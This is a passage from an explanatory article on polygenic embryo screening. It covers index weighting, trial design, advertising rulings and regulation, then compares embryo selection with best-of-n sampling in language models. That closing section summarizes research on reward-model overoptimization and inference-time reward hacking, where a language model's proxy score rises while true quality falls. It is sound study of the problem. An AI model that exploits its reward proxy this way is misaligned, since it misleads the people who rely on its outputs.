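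An index spreads the gain over all its traits. Suppose it contains $k$ uncorrelated scores with equal weights. The standard deviation of their sum among the embryos is $\sqrt{k}$ times that of one score, so the top embryo's sum is $\sqrt{k}$ times as far above average. That advantage is divided among $k$ traits, so each gets $\sqrt{k}/k$, or $1/\sqrt{k}$, of the gain it would have had if embryos were chosen on its score alone.

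The table applies this to the 7.1 IQ points a couple could expect to gain by choosing among ten embryos with Nucleus's intelligence score. The last column gives the total gain over all traits, with the gain from selecting on a single trait set to 1.

| Traits in the index | Share of its gain each trait keeps | Gain in IQ points | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 7.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 50% | 3.6 | 2 |
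| 9 | 33% | 2.4 | 3 |
| 20 | 22% | 1.6 | 4.5 |

A company that advertises its best result for each of 20 traits is therefore describing 20 different embryos, and no couple can expect all of those gains from one child. The total gain still rises with the number of traits, so parents who care about 20 traits do better by using all 20 scores than by using one. Capalbo and colleagues report that modeling studies of diseases have found the same pattern.

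Choosing on many scores dilutes the gain in each trait less when the scores are positively correlated. With 20 scores, each trait would keep 38% of its gain if every pair had a correlation of 0.1, compared with 22% if the scores were uncorrelated.

Unequal weights matter more. In an index of four uncorrelated scores where one has three times the weight of each of the others, the trait with the most weight keeps 87% of the gain it would get if selected for alone, and each of the others keeps 29%. Genomic Prediction's health index shows this pattern. When Widen and colleagues used it to choose among unrelated people, it reduced type 2 diabetes and coronary artery disease about as much as selecting on each disease's own score would have. It did much less than the single-disease scores to reduce inflammatory bowel disease and basal cell carcinoma, which have little or no weight in the index.

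### A health index measured in years

Genomic Prediction's published index has a simple form:

$$I = \sum_d l_d\,(\rho_d - r_d)$$

For each disease $d$, $\rho_d$ is the average person's lifetime risk, $r_d$ is the embryo's predicted risk, and $l_d$ is the number of years by which the disease shortens life. If a disease shortens life by eight years and an embryo's risk is 15% instead of the average 20%, the embryo gains 8 × 0.05, or 0.4 years. Adding up the gains and losses for all the diseases gives one number for ranking the embryos. Herasight's longevity index, which Soufi mentions, also combines the disease scores into one figure.

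Among unrelated people, choosing the best of ten by Genomic Prediction's index saved about 4 disability-adjusted life years, and the best of five about 3. A disability-adjusted life year is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Siblings vary less, so for embryos the figures would be closer to 2.8 and 2.1, and lower still after accounting for failed transfers.

Those benefits are large if real, but the sum probably overstates them. Obesity shortens life partly by causing diabetes and heart disease, so an index that subtracts years for all three counts some of the same years more than once. Heart attack and coronary artery disease overlap even more. Widen and colleagues left heart attacks out when they measured the index's benefits, to avoid counting them twice, but kept both conditions in the index used for selection. Heart disease therefore gets more weight than its effect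 on lifespan justifies.

The weights also leave out suffering. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* describes the company's index as weighted by prevalence and quality-adjusted life years. Treff and colleagues also used the term "quality-adjusted", but their weights were only years of life lost, and they listed adding quality of life as a future improvement.

Leaving out years lived in poor health can greatly change how diseases compare. Suppose that schizophrenia and heart disease both cause people to die at 70 instead of 80. Schizophrenia begins at 25 and halves the value of each year lived with it, while heart disease begins at 65 and reduces the value of each year by a fifth. A person with either disease loses 10 years of life. When years lived in poor health are also counted, the loss is 32.5 healthy years for schizophrenia (10 + 0.5 × 45) and 11 for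 heart disease (10 + 0.2 × 5).

### Three embryos and three sets of weights

Take an invented couple, one of whom has schizophrenia, with three embryos.

| Embryo | Risk of heart disease | Risk of schizophrenia | Predicted IQ, compared with the couple's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 9.5% | 2 points lower |
| B | 26% | 5.5% | The same |
| C | 27% | 8% | 6 points higher |

The couple could rank these embryos by expected years of life lost, using 10 years for each disease, or by expected healthy years lost, using the figures of 11 and 32.5. They could also add IQ to the healthy-years ranking, counting each point as three months of healthy life. The next table gives the expected loss in years, so the lowest number in each column is the best.

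| Embryo | Years of life | Healthy years | Healthy years, with credit for IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **2.8** | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| B | 3.2 | **4.6** | 4.6 |
| C | 3.5 | 5.6 | **4.1** |

Embryo B's predicted IQ is the couple's average, so it gets no credit for IQ and stays at 4.6, while embryo C drops to 4.1 because of its credit.

Each set of weights ranks a different embryo first, although the DNA and the predictions are the same. A better heart disease score wouldn't settle which embryo to choose, because the three rankings use the same risk estimates but differ in how much weight they give to a year of illness or an IQ point.

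### Dashboards and the choice of weights

Instead of combining the scores into an index, a company can show parents every score on a dashboard and let them decide how to weigh them. According to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, Nucleus's software lets parents compare hundreds of traits in up to 20 embryos. In *My Family's Embryo Selection Process*, the blogger nudgedice describes getting eight embryos from two rounds of IVF and then receiving Herasight's predictions, most of them about disease.

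A dashboard lets each family decide how much weight to give each disease. Treff and colleagues acknowledge that patients may care more about some diseases than others, and a couple who have watched a parent die of Alzheimer's may reasonably give it more weight than an index would. But people are bad at combining dozens of probabilities in their heads, and Anomaly himself calls this a difficulty for customers.

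Percentiles make it harder to compare risks across diseases. With the scores used in the earlier examples, moving from the 50th to the 95th percentile of risk for schizophrenia adds about 1.7 percentage points to a child's risk, while moving from the 50th to only the 60th percentile for type 2 diabetes adds about 3.1. Parents looking for high percentiles in a report would notice the first and probably overlook the second. They might still be right to worry more about schizophrenia, but they should know that they are weighing a smaller change in risk against a larger one.

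Long reports also make most embryos look flawed. If a company reports on 20 unrelated diseases, an embryo has a 64% chance of being in the top 5% of risk for at least one. Capalbo and colleagues mention a few prospective parents who decided after screening not to transfer any embryo. Genomic Prediction surveyed eight patients whose embryos it had tested. Six reported little or no regret and low anxiety, and seven found the report easy to understand. The survey is weak evidence either way because it was so small and the company ran it on its own patients.

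Simple rules reduce the overload, but they still assign weights. Many of GeneSmith's contacts, for example, first rule out any embryo whose risk of a serious disease is above a cutoff. This treats a risk just above the cutoff as decisive and one just below it as irrelevant.

Leaving a disease out of an index gives it a weight of zero. Widen and colleagues describe their choice of 20 diseases as partly idiosyncratic, since it depended on which scores worked well. In 2020 Genomic Prediction tested embryos of Asian ancestry for only three conditions: type 2 diabetes, high cholesterol and hypertension. Because of gaps in the data, their reports gave no weight to cancer, however much the parents cared about it. The unadjusted health index also gives some weight to sex, the problem that Polyakov's group raised. Widen and colleagues also calculated a sex-neutral version.

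Neither a company nor a couple is ideally suited to set the weights. A company has to put a number on how bad each disease is, and an average figure can't reflect what a particular family fears. Parents know their own fears, but Capalbo and colleagues point out that most have little insight into what living with these conditions is like. The person born from the chosen embryo has no say, and might value the traits quite differently from the company or the parents.

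A company could at least publish its weights, let parents change them, and show how much a weight would have to change before another embryo ranked first. For the invented couple, who count healthy years, embryo C ranks above B once they value an IQ point at more than about eight weeks of healthy life.

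## Who checks the companies' claims, and what have they found?

A couple can decide how to weigh a child's IQ against years of healthy life, but they can't check the predictions themselves. If a prediction is wrong, they will find out decades later or never, because one child's life is compatible with almost any predicted probability. The checking therefore falls to journal reviewers, rival companies, an advertising watchdog, medical societies and regulators.

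### The trial nobody has run

Nobody has followed children born after polygenic embryo screening to the ages at which most of the predicted outcomes appear. A company first announced such a birth in 2021, and that child is barely old enough for school. Every claimed benefit therefore rests on models and on tests of adult siblings. *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), an ethics committee opinion from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, cites the view that such backward-looking data can't prove the scores' value and that researchers need to follow embryos' outcomes over the long term.

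In a proper trial, researchers would randomly assign couples with several embryos to one of two groups. One group would transfer the embryo with the best score, and the other would let the clinic choose as usual. For a trait such as IQ, the total number of children needed is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{31.4\,\sigma^2}{G^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the trait's standard deviation and $G$ is the expected gain. For a disease, it is roughly

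$$N \approx \frac{15.7\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_0$ is the risk without selection and $p_1$ the risk with it. The constants give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The table applies these formulas to a choice among five embryos, using Nucleus's scores for IQ and type 2 diabetes and the earlier worked example for schizophrenia. The last two columns show the results if half of transfers fail.

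| Outcome | Expected effect | Children needed | Effect with failed transfers | Children needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ | 5.4 points | 240 | 3.0 points | 790 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 20% to 10% | 390 | 20% to 14% | 1,200 |
| Schizophrenia | 1% to 0.51% | 9,800 | 1% to 0.70% | 29,000 |

Families drop out of long studies, so a real trial would need to enroll more of them. Researchers who enrolled couples in 2027 could test the children's IQ at age ten, in about 2038. They would have to wait until the late 2060s to measure rates of schizophrenia, which usually appears before 40, and until nearly the end of the century to measure lifetime rates of diabetes.

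IQ prediction, the most disputed thing the companies sell, is thus the quickest to test. At Genomic Prediction's price of $3,250 for five embryos, scoring the embryos of 790 couples would cost about $2.6 million, less than a tenth of the $32 million that, according to Simplify, Nucleus has raised. Recruiting couples would be harder than paying for the scoring, since people who pay $30,000 or more to choose an embryo are unlikely to let chance decide whether they can. Researchers would probably have to offer free screening to couples who are having IVF anyway.

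The researchers would also have to withhold the scores from the parents in both groups. ASRM warns that scores might influence how people raise their children. If parents who expect a clever child buy more books, a trial in which they knew the scores could show a gain even if the scores predicted nothing.

By the time a forty-year trial ended, the product it tested would also no longer be on sale. The best scores for IQ explained about 4% of the variation in 2019 and about 19% in 2026. The sibling tests are quicker and can keep up with new scores, so both companies and academics rely on them. These tests can't show how children will fare in the 2060s or how parents behave after seeing a ranking of their embryos.

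### What peer review could and couldn't check

Herasight did submit its intelligence score to peer review. The journal published the paper in 2026 with a note above it in which the editor is unusually frank about how the journal reached its decision.

All three reviewers first asked for a revision with full details of the algorithm. The editor agreed, arguing that openness would strengthen the science more than it would harm the company. Herasight's researchers addressed every other comment but withheld the algorithm, citing common practice in scientific publishing. Two reviewers accepted the omission, and the third strongly recommended rejection.

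The editors then reviewed other publishers' policies, which mostly leave such cases to editorial judgment, and noted that leading journals had published papers with proprietary details missing. They accepted the paper but said this was not an endorsement. The editor wrote that without the algorithm, nobody can independently verify the figures for how much variation the score explains, although outsiders can verify other key findings. The editor also disclosed that one of the journal's associate editors consults for Herasight. The associate editor had no part in handling the paper and learned of the reviews only after the final decision.

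Herasight's researchers replied in a statement. They see the paper's contribution as what the validation reveals about the genetics of cognitive ability, and they point out that any researcher with approved access to the British and American datasets can repeat their methods. They could not fully disclose the score's weights or how they built it because both underlie a commercial product they actively maintain. Instead, they built a benchmark score from public data and reported that it led to the same conclusions.

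The benchmark is useful to geneticists but only partly addresses what customers need to know. It lets outsiders check the general finding that a score for cognitive ability loses little of its predictive power between siblings in UK Biobank. But parents are paying for Herasight's score because it is supposed to be better than anything built from public data, and nobody outside the company can confirm that it is. Herasight also actively maintains the product, so the score a couple buys next year may differ from the one the reviewers read about.

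Outsiders could test a company's secret score without learning its weights. An independent group would send the company siblings' DNA data that it had never seen, withhold the siblings' test results, and then compare those results with the company's scores. The twins in the Twins Early Development Study would be obvious candidates.

Nucleus published the weights of its Origin disease models, so any group with a suitable biobank can test them. It presented its intelligence model in a separate white paper.

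### Competitors as critics

Much of the detailed criticism has come from the companies themselves, which have the expertise to find each other's mistakes and a commercial reason to look. According to Astral Codex Ten, when Herasight launched publicly in July 2025, it challenged several competitors' scientific rigor and was harshest about Nucleus, whose predictions it called misleading and unreliable. Herasight argued that companies differ dramatically in how well their scores predict, how well those scores work across ancestries and how well the companies support their claims, and it concluded that its own scores were the best on the market.

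Criticism from competitors is worth considering despite its motive, because some of it has held up. Herasight's complaint that Genomic Prediction's calculator compared unrelated people instead of siblings was correct, and Klausner and colleagues, who sell nothing, made it too. Herasight also found, from customer reports, that Nucleus had apparently reused old public models for nine diseases, and anyone with the same reports could check this. But a company has no reason to look as hard for flaws in its own scores, and a mistake that all the sellers share, such as ignoring failed transfers, may go unmentioned until an outsider raises it.

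The Origin release three months later partly addressed Herasight's criticism, but it came too late to help customers who had already chosen an embryo using the earlier reports.

In November 2025 the dispute moved from methods to honesty. Nucleus bought more than 1,000 advertisements in New York subway cars and as many on the streets, with slogans such as "Have your best baby" and "IQ is 50% genetic." TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics subway ad blitz triggers fraud allegations and a competitor lawsuit* (2025) reports that critics accused the company of plagiarizing white papers and using AI to generate customer testimonials and blog posts. In its account, Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, mostly accused competitors in response and offered little substantive rebuttal. The article also mentions a lawsuit involving a competitor.

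Customers have no outcomes to judge by, so they must rely on what the company publishes about itself. If some of that material is copied or invented, they have less reason to believe the rest. Copying or invention doesn't directly show whether the scores work, since a company could copy a white paper and still sell an accurate test.

The subway slogan about IQ is misleading in a different way. Its 50% is a reasonable, perhaps even low, estimate of how much genes contribute to differences in IQ among people, but it doesn't measure how well the test predicts IQ or how much a couple can gain from it. Nucleus's own score explains about 19% of the variation in IQ, and only around half of the genetic variation lies among the embryos of one couple. Choosing an embryo therefore settles far less than half of a child's IQ.

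### The advertising ruling

On September 11, 2026, the National Advertising Division (NAD), which the American advertising industry set up to police itself, recommended that Nucleus modify or drop certain claims for its IVF+ package. According to Radar Digital, the NAD found that Nucleus's evidence did not prove that the company can tell which embryo will become the most intelligent. It also objected to advertisements implying that Nucleus can reliably predict a child's height, eye color and hair color, and how people's risks of some diseases would differ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) summarizes the finding as overstated accuracy.

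Nucleus's own figures support the conclusion about IQ. The model that earlier gave a 64% chance of picking the better of two embryos also works for five. If the score is as accurate as Nucleus reports, the top-scoring embryo would turn out to have the highest IQ of the five about 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. An advertiser could therefore honestly claim an average gain of about five IQ points, but not the ability to tell which child will be the cleverest.

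The NAD ruled on what the advertisements conveyed, so critics overstate the ruling when they cite it as proof that the scores don't work. A company can exaggerate the abilities of even a test that works. DNA predicts blue versus brown eyes well, for example, because a few strong variants account for most of the difference, but a company could still advertise more accuracy than the test has for the shades in between.

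Nucleus disagreed with the conclusions and announced an appeal. Appeals go to the National Advertising Review Board, which, like the NAD, is part of BBB National Programs. The board can be just as strict as the NAD. In May 2026, after a dietary supplement maker appealed an NAD decision, the board recommended that the company drop or change several health claims (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Review Board Recommends Niagen Modify or Discontinue Certain Tru Niagen*, 2026). Press coverage of Nucleus up to early December 2026 does not report the outcome of its appeal.

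Following the NAD's recommendations is voluntary. If an advertiser won't commit to following one, the NAD can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government agency that polices deceptive advertising, and the FTC decides whether to investigate. The NAD made such a referral in August 2025 for a chain of longevity clinics, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Refers Next Health Executive Physical Health-Related Claims* (2025). The NAD also judges advertisements, not products, and almost three months after the ruling, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* still described Nucleus as offering predictions of height, eye color and intelligence.

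Customers could sue, but a recent case about ordinary preimplantation testing suggests that they would struggle. Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims* reports that a federal judge in Colorado threw out a proposed class action over the marketing of such tests because none of the patients claimed that their own test had been inaccurate or had caused a miscarriage or failed pregnancy. If other judges require the same, buyers of polygenic scores will be in a worse position than those patients. Hardly any parent could show that their report was inaccurate, because while a chromosome count can be plainly wrong, a 5% risk of schizophrenia is consistent with the child either developing it or not.

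### What the medical societies advise

Professional bodies have been consistently negative about polygenic embryo screening. In December 2025, ASRM's committees concluded that it is unproven, that clinics should not offer it as a service, and that anyone who uses it should do so only in research supervised by an ethics review board. They declined to discuss selection for intelligence or height because, they said, choosing traits lies outside reproductive medicine.

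The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics had reached a similar position in 2024. It noted that few published studies supported the test, and judged that the risks of harm to the parents or the future child outweighed the benefits at the time, Medical Xpress (2024) reported. The European Society of Human Genetics and the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology also consider clinical use premature, according to ASRM.

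ASRM's best argument is that relative risks can mislead patients. In one of its examples, selection lowers the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%, but the disease is so rare that the absolute reduction is only 0.12 percentage points. The committees also point out, as companies rarely do, that couples who want several children usually transfer the best-scoring embryo first, so the family may come to see the younger siblings as less healthy.

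Other parts of the case are weaker. ASRM says polygenic scores explain 5% to 10% of clinical variation. That fits schizophrenia, but the best scores for type 2 diabetes now explain more than 20% of liability. In its press release, ASRM (2025) went further and said that current evidence does not support the scores' predictive accuracy. The sibling studies do support it for several common diseases, at least in people of European ancestry. They do not establish clinical value, meaning that children are better off because their parents used the test.

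ASRM wants safety and efficacy settled before clinics offer the test, but it acknowledges that nobody can assess long-term validity for decades. Read literally, that standard would rule out clinical use for most diseases until at least the 2060s. Yet ASRM's ethics committee accepts embryo testing for single-gene conditions that begin in adulthood, including variants that only predispose a person to disease, even though no trial first followed children born after such testing to old age. The difference is that a *BRCA1* variant changes a woman's risk far more than a polygenic score does, and doctors can see its effects in thousands of adult carriers. So the disagreement is about how strong a prediction must be before doctors will act on evidence from adults.

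No one is required to follow these opinions. Many IVF clinics still decline to offer the scores, according to the Startup Fortune article on Simplify, but Nucleus reported in August 2026 that it was working with more than 170 clinics worldwide.

### The law in the United States

No federal rule limits which traits an American company can score embryos for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not approve polygenic scores the way it approves drugs. Most of these genetic tests count as laboratory-developed tests, which are designed and run by the same laboratory, and the FDA has long regulated these very little. It adopted a rule in 2024 to phase in oversight, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025.

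Clinical laboratories need federal certification, which concerns the quality of their measurements. Inspectors may look at how well a laboratory reads an embryo's DNA, the step in scoring that already works best. But nobody has to show the government that the score predicts a child's health.

Dividing the work between companies makes oversight even harder. Nucleus entered the embryo market by scoring raw data from Genomic Prediction's tests, so it supplied software and a forecast without handling the embryo's cells. It presents the product as information to help parents choose, and CBS News says the results come in a sleek, user-friendly menu. A regulator might still classify software that ranks embryos by disease risk as a medical device, but so far the FDA has not done so.

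New York is stricter than most states because it requires its own approval of tests that laboratories develop themselves. This probably explains why Nucleus could not offer its service there even while it was advertising in the subway.

Groups calling for regulation have different objections. In *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025) describe federal oversight as fragmented and inadequate and want Congress to step in. They oppose embryo selection in general because they believe it stigmatizes disability and erodes unconditional love. Better evidence for the scores would therefore not change their minds. ASRM's complaint is narrower, and a rule that only required trials might satisfy it.

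### The law in Britain and its loophole

British clinics need a license to test embryos, and the law allows testing only for listed purposes, chiefly to avoid serious inherited illness and chromosome abnormalities. Ranking embryos by a polygenic score is not a listed purpose. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, decides which single-gene conditions clinics may test for.

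However, British clinics are allowed to count an embryo's chromosomes, and the raw data from that test contain other genetic information. Some British couples have asked their clinics for these data so that an American company can score their embryos. Herasight's method of reconstructing an embryo's genome makes this possible without a second biopsy.

The British clinic never runs a forbidden test in this arrangement. The regulator has no authority over the company that calculates the scores, and the couple return knowing which embryo they prefer. In *Embryo testing*, Ilic (2026) considers what limits to set now that technology reveals more about embryos than is clinically useful.

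Both obvious places to draw that line have problems. Lawmakers could forbid clinics to hand over the data, but an embryo's DNA comes entirely from its parents, so the data are partly about them, and patients have a strong claim to their own medical information. Lawmakers could instead forbid clinics to transfer an embryo because of its polygenic score, but a couple could get around that by asking for embryo number three without giving a reason. Meanwhile, the loophole mainly helps people who can afford Herasight's fee on top of the cost of IVF.

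India also restricts some embryo testing, but Nucleus announced joint ventures there and in the Middle East in March 2026, according to the Startup Fortune article.

### Are parents entitled to imperfect information?

Companies and their supporters argue that parents have a right to any available information about their embryos, even if it is uncertain. ACMG observed that opinion papers on the subject had focused on this right. Sadeghi adds that health is only part of what parents want. "They want us to thrive," he told CBS News, mentioning sport and good schools.

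The argument for using polygenic scores is strongest for a couple who already have five healthy-looking frozen embryos. They must choose one somehow, and in the Chinese breast cancer study, choosing by appearance was no better than choosing at random. A weak prediction is better than a random choice, provided that it has some accuracy for this particular couple and costs them little. Society also lets parents act on weaker clues. People who choose a sperm donor routinely see his height and education, and no one requires a forty-year trial first.

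ASRM replies that autonomy depends on accurate and meaningful information, and that it can't by itself justify the widespread use of an unsettled technology. Patients who trust a score too much may go through extra rounds of IVF to find a better embryo, or reject embryos that would have become healthy children. Scientific American published a similar warning about Nucleus, calling the company's talk of "genetic optimization" marketing that tramples over legitimate science.

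This reply is a stronger objection to the advertising than to the test itself. If the danger is that parents misunderstand the scores, a natural remedy is to require sellers to report them properly, with absolute risks, results from siblings, an allowance for failed transfers and a margin of error for the couple's ancestry. Clinics also apply a looser standard to another test, since they routinely count embryos' chromosomes despite doubts about whether this prevents miscarriages.

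The right to information supports a couple who want to know more about embryos they already have, but it gives much less support to company marketing that encourages fertile couples to start IVF, with its costs and medical risks, for the sake of a score. Those couples need good evidence that the benefit is worth it, and nobody can offer them data on how children selected this way have turned out.

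Some critics would object even to a perfect score. Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, finds it sinister that a company helps parents pick the embryo they consider most genetically acceptable. Sadeghi rejects the label, and in Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies* he defines "best" as using science to reduce disease risk, with a prediction of height for those who are interested. That definition fits the disease scores better than the IQ score, which is also on offer. A trial with 790 children could show whether the IQ score works, but a score that worked would presumably worry Ball more.

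## How does embryo selection compare with other machine learning systems that optimize a proxy?

A trial of embryo selection would take decades, but AI developers use nearly the same procedure, called best-of-$n$ sampling, on language models and can check the results within hours. They draw $n$ responses to one prompt, score each, and keep the one with the highest score (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*). The scorer is usually a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which responses people will prefer.

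| | Embryo selection | Best-of-$n$ sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Embryos from one couple | Responses to one prompt |
| Why they differ | Each inherits a random mix of the parents' DNA | The model picks its words partly at random |
| Scorer | Polygenic score, fitted to adults' DNA and records | Reward model, fitted to people's comparisons |
| Target | The child's health or ability | The real quality of the response |
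| Typical number | 5 to 10 | From a handful to thousands |

Research on best-of-$n$ sampling can therefore suggest what to expect when parents optimize a polygenic score, if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter.

### Measuring selection pressure

The more candidates there are, the harder selection pushes on the proxy. AI researchers measure this pressure by how much the winners differ, as a group, from ordinary candidates. Their usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats. For best-of-$n$ sampling it is

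$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive the formula, let $u$ be a candidate's percentile by score, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The highest scorer of $n$ candidates is $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as an ordinary candidate to fall near $u$, because the other $n-1$ must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio among winners, or $\ln n$ plus $(n-1)$ times their average $\ln u$. That average is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

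| Candidates | Selection pressure (nats) | Winner's average score, in standard deviations above the candidates' mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.27 |

The last column is $E_n$ from the earlier formula for the gain. Both measures rise slowly with the number of candidates, so choosing among 60,000 applies only about seven times as much pressure as choosing among ten.

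Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, so the true pressure never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as the number of candidates increases. The formula is nearly exact when candidates rarely repeat. One couple's chromosomes can combine in about 70 trillion ways, even without counting the exchange of segments between them, so the error is negligible for embryos.

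The same team showed that the winner's score beats a fresh candidate's at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 83% with five embryos. But a higher score doesn't guarantee a higher outcome. If Nucleus's intelligence score is as accurate as the company reports, a child selected from five embryos would have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling only about 64% of the time.

### What happens when the pressure rises

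In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as selection on a proxy gets stronger. They needed far more judgments of quality than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its scores as true quality. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of those comparisons. They then selected responses by proxy score and checked the gold score of each selected response.

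At first, both scores rose with $n$. Beyond a certain point the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that the gain in gold score fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate at which true quality improves, and $\beta$ determines how quickly further optimization erodes the gain. True quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, the chosen response is no better than a random one. The team chose this curve using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

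The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for language models can't be used to predict results for embryos, but the shape of the curve is informative. If true quality peaked at 1,000 candidates, choosing from five would give 60% of the greatest possible gain, and choosing from ten would give 74%. So even if polygenic scores had a flaw of this kind, couples with ten embryos would probably be on the rising part of the curve.

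Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a similar curve, which Gao's team had fitted to reinforcement learning, also describes training methods without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-$n$ sampling suffers from the problem when $n$ is large. The paper also studies a softer version of best-of-$n$ that lets developers choose a point between picking a response at random and always taking the one with the top score.

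Researchers have since made best-of-$n$ sampling more robust. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose and then fell as standard best-of-$n$ drew more responses. Accuracy kept rising with the paper's method, which scores responses pessimistically when they are unfamiliar to the reward model. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judged methods by how often their responses win a comparison. They found that best-of-$n$ is still vulnerable to the same problem by this measure, and proposed a variant that provably removes it.

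Picking more randomly or more cautiously wouldn't do much for a couple with ten embryos. Picking more randomly helps only when the top score is past the point where higher scores start to mean worse outcomes. Caution changes a ranking only if some candidates' scores are less certain than others, and a polygenic score is about equally uncertain for all of one couple's embryos. Couples of mixed ancestry are a partial exception, because the score's weights are more accurate for some stretches of their DNA than for others.

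### Pressure or data: which one limits the gain?

The closest theoretical match to embryo selection is from September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the task as choosing among independent draws from a bell curve with only noisy information about which is best. They proved that the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

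where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the selection pressure, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit.

The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, three sizes of proxy, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$), and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of $M$. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only 40%. The exact form is less certain than the slow growth, because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well.

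For embryos, $K$ is the tighter limit. At 1.40 nats, no selection method could gain more than 1.67 standard deviations, and taking the top one of ten gains 1.54 if the score is perfect, so a cleverer selection rule could add very little. A couple would need more eggs to raise $K$, whereas a language-model developer can easily raise it by drawing more responses, until the reward model's training data become the limit.

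The theory's account of data doesn't carry over to embryos. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a comparison gives information only about the two responses in it. A polygenic score instead uses weights estimated for each variant, and the same weights can be applied to any embryo. More data therefore bring its accuracy closer to a limit set by how much of the trait common variants can explain.

### Goodhart's law and random error

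The rise and fall of the gold score is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. The popular version is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

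Regressional Goodhart requires only random error. If a proxy equals the target plus noise, the candidate with the highest proxy value probably has both a good true value and lucky noise, so its true value tends to fall short of the proxy. When both parts follow bell curves and the noise averages zero, the expected true value is

$$E[G \mid M=m] = \mu + (m-\mu)\,\frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G)+\text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

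where $G$ is the target, $M$ the proxy and $\mu$ their shared mean. Suppose noise makes up four fifths of the variance in a raw estimate of IQ. An embryo that seems to be 10 points above its siblings' average should then be expected to end up 2 points above it.

A calibrated prediction already includes this correction. Methods for building polygenic scores shrink the estimated effects, and companies can check the size of the remaining effect in siblings. If a calibrated report puts an embryo 5 points above its siblings' average, embryos with that prediction will average 5 points above, even if parents chose each one for its top score. This is why *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls the regressional form the easiest to beat and recommends using Bayes' rule.

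Manheim and Garrabrant say that this form can't be avoided, and in another sense they are right. A couple who knew each embryo's future IQ could gain 16 points by choosing among ten, compared with about 7 using Nucleus's score. Calibration corrects the forecast but doesn't recover the other 9 points. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an early version of the four categories, argues that such losses are ordinary prediction error and fall outside the point of Goodhart's law, which concerns things going unexpectedly wrong. That view seems to fit embryo selection better, because parents with a calibrated report have no reason to be surprised.

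Regressional error also can't explain a fall in true quality, because under the formula a higher proxy value always means a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that something else must have caused the downturn in their experiments.

### When the correlation has the wrong cause

Causal Goodhart is a bigger problem for polygenic scores. It can occur when a proxy predicts the target only because both depend on a third factor that selection doesn't change. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to favor long answers. If informative answers tend to be long, length predicts quality, but picking the longest answer doesn't make it more informative.

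Family background plays the same role in an education score, since all of a couple's embryos share it. The attenuation ratio for schooling is 0.56, so a forecast calibrated on unrelated people would overstate the gain from selection by almost 80%. Calibration corrects this error only if it is done on siblings.

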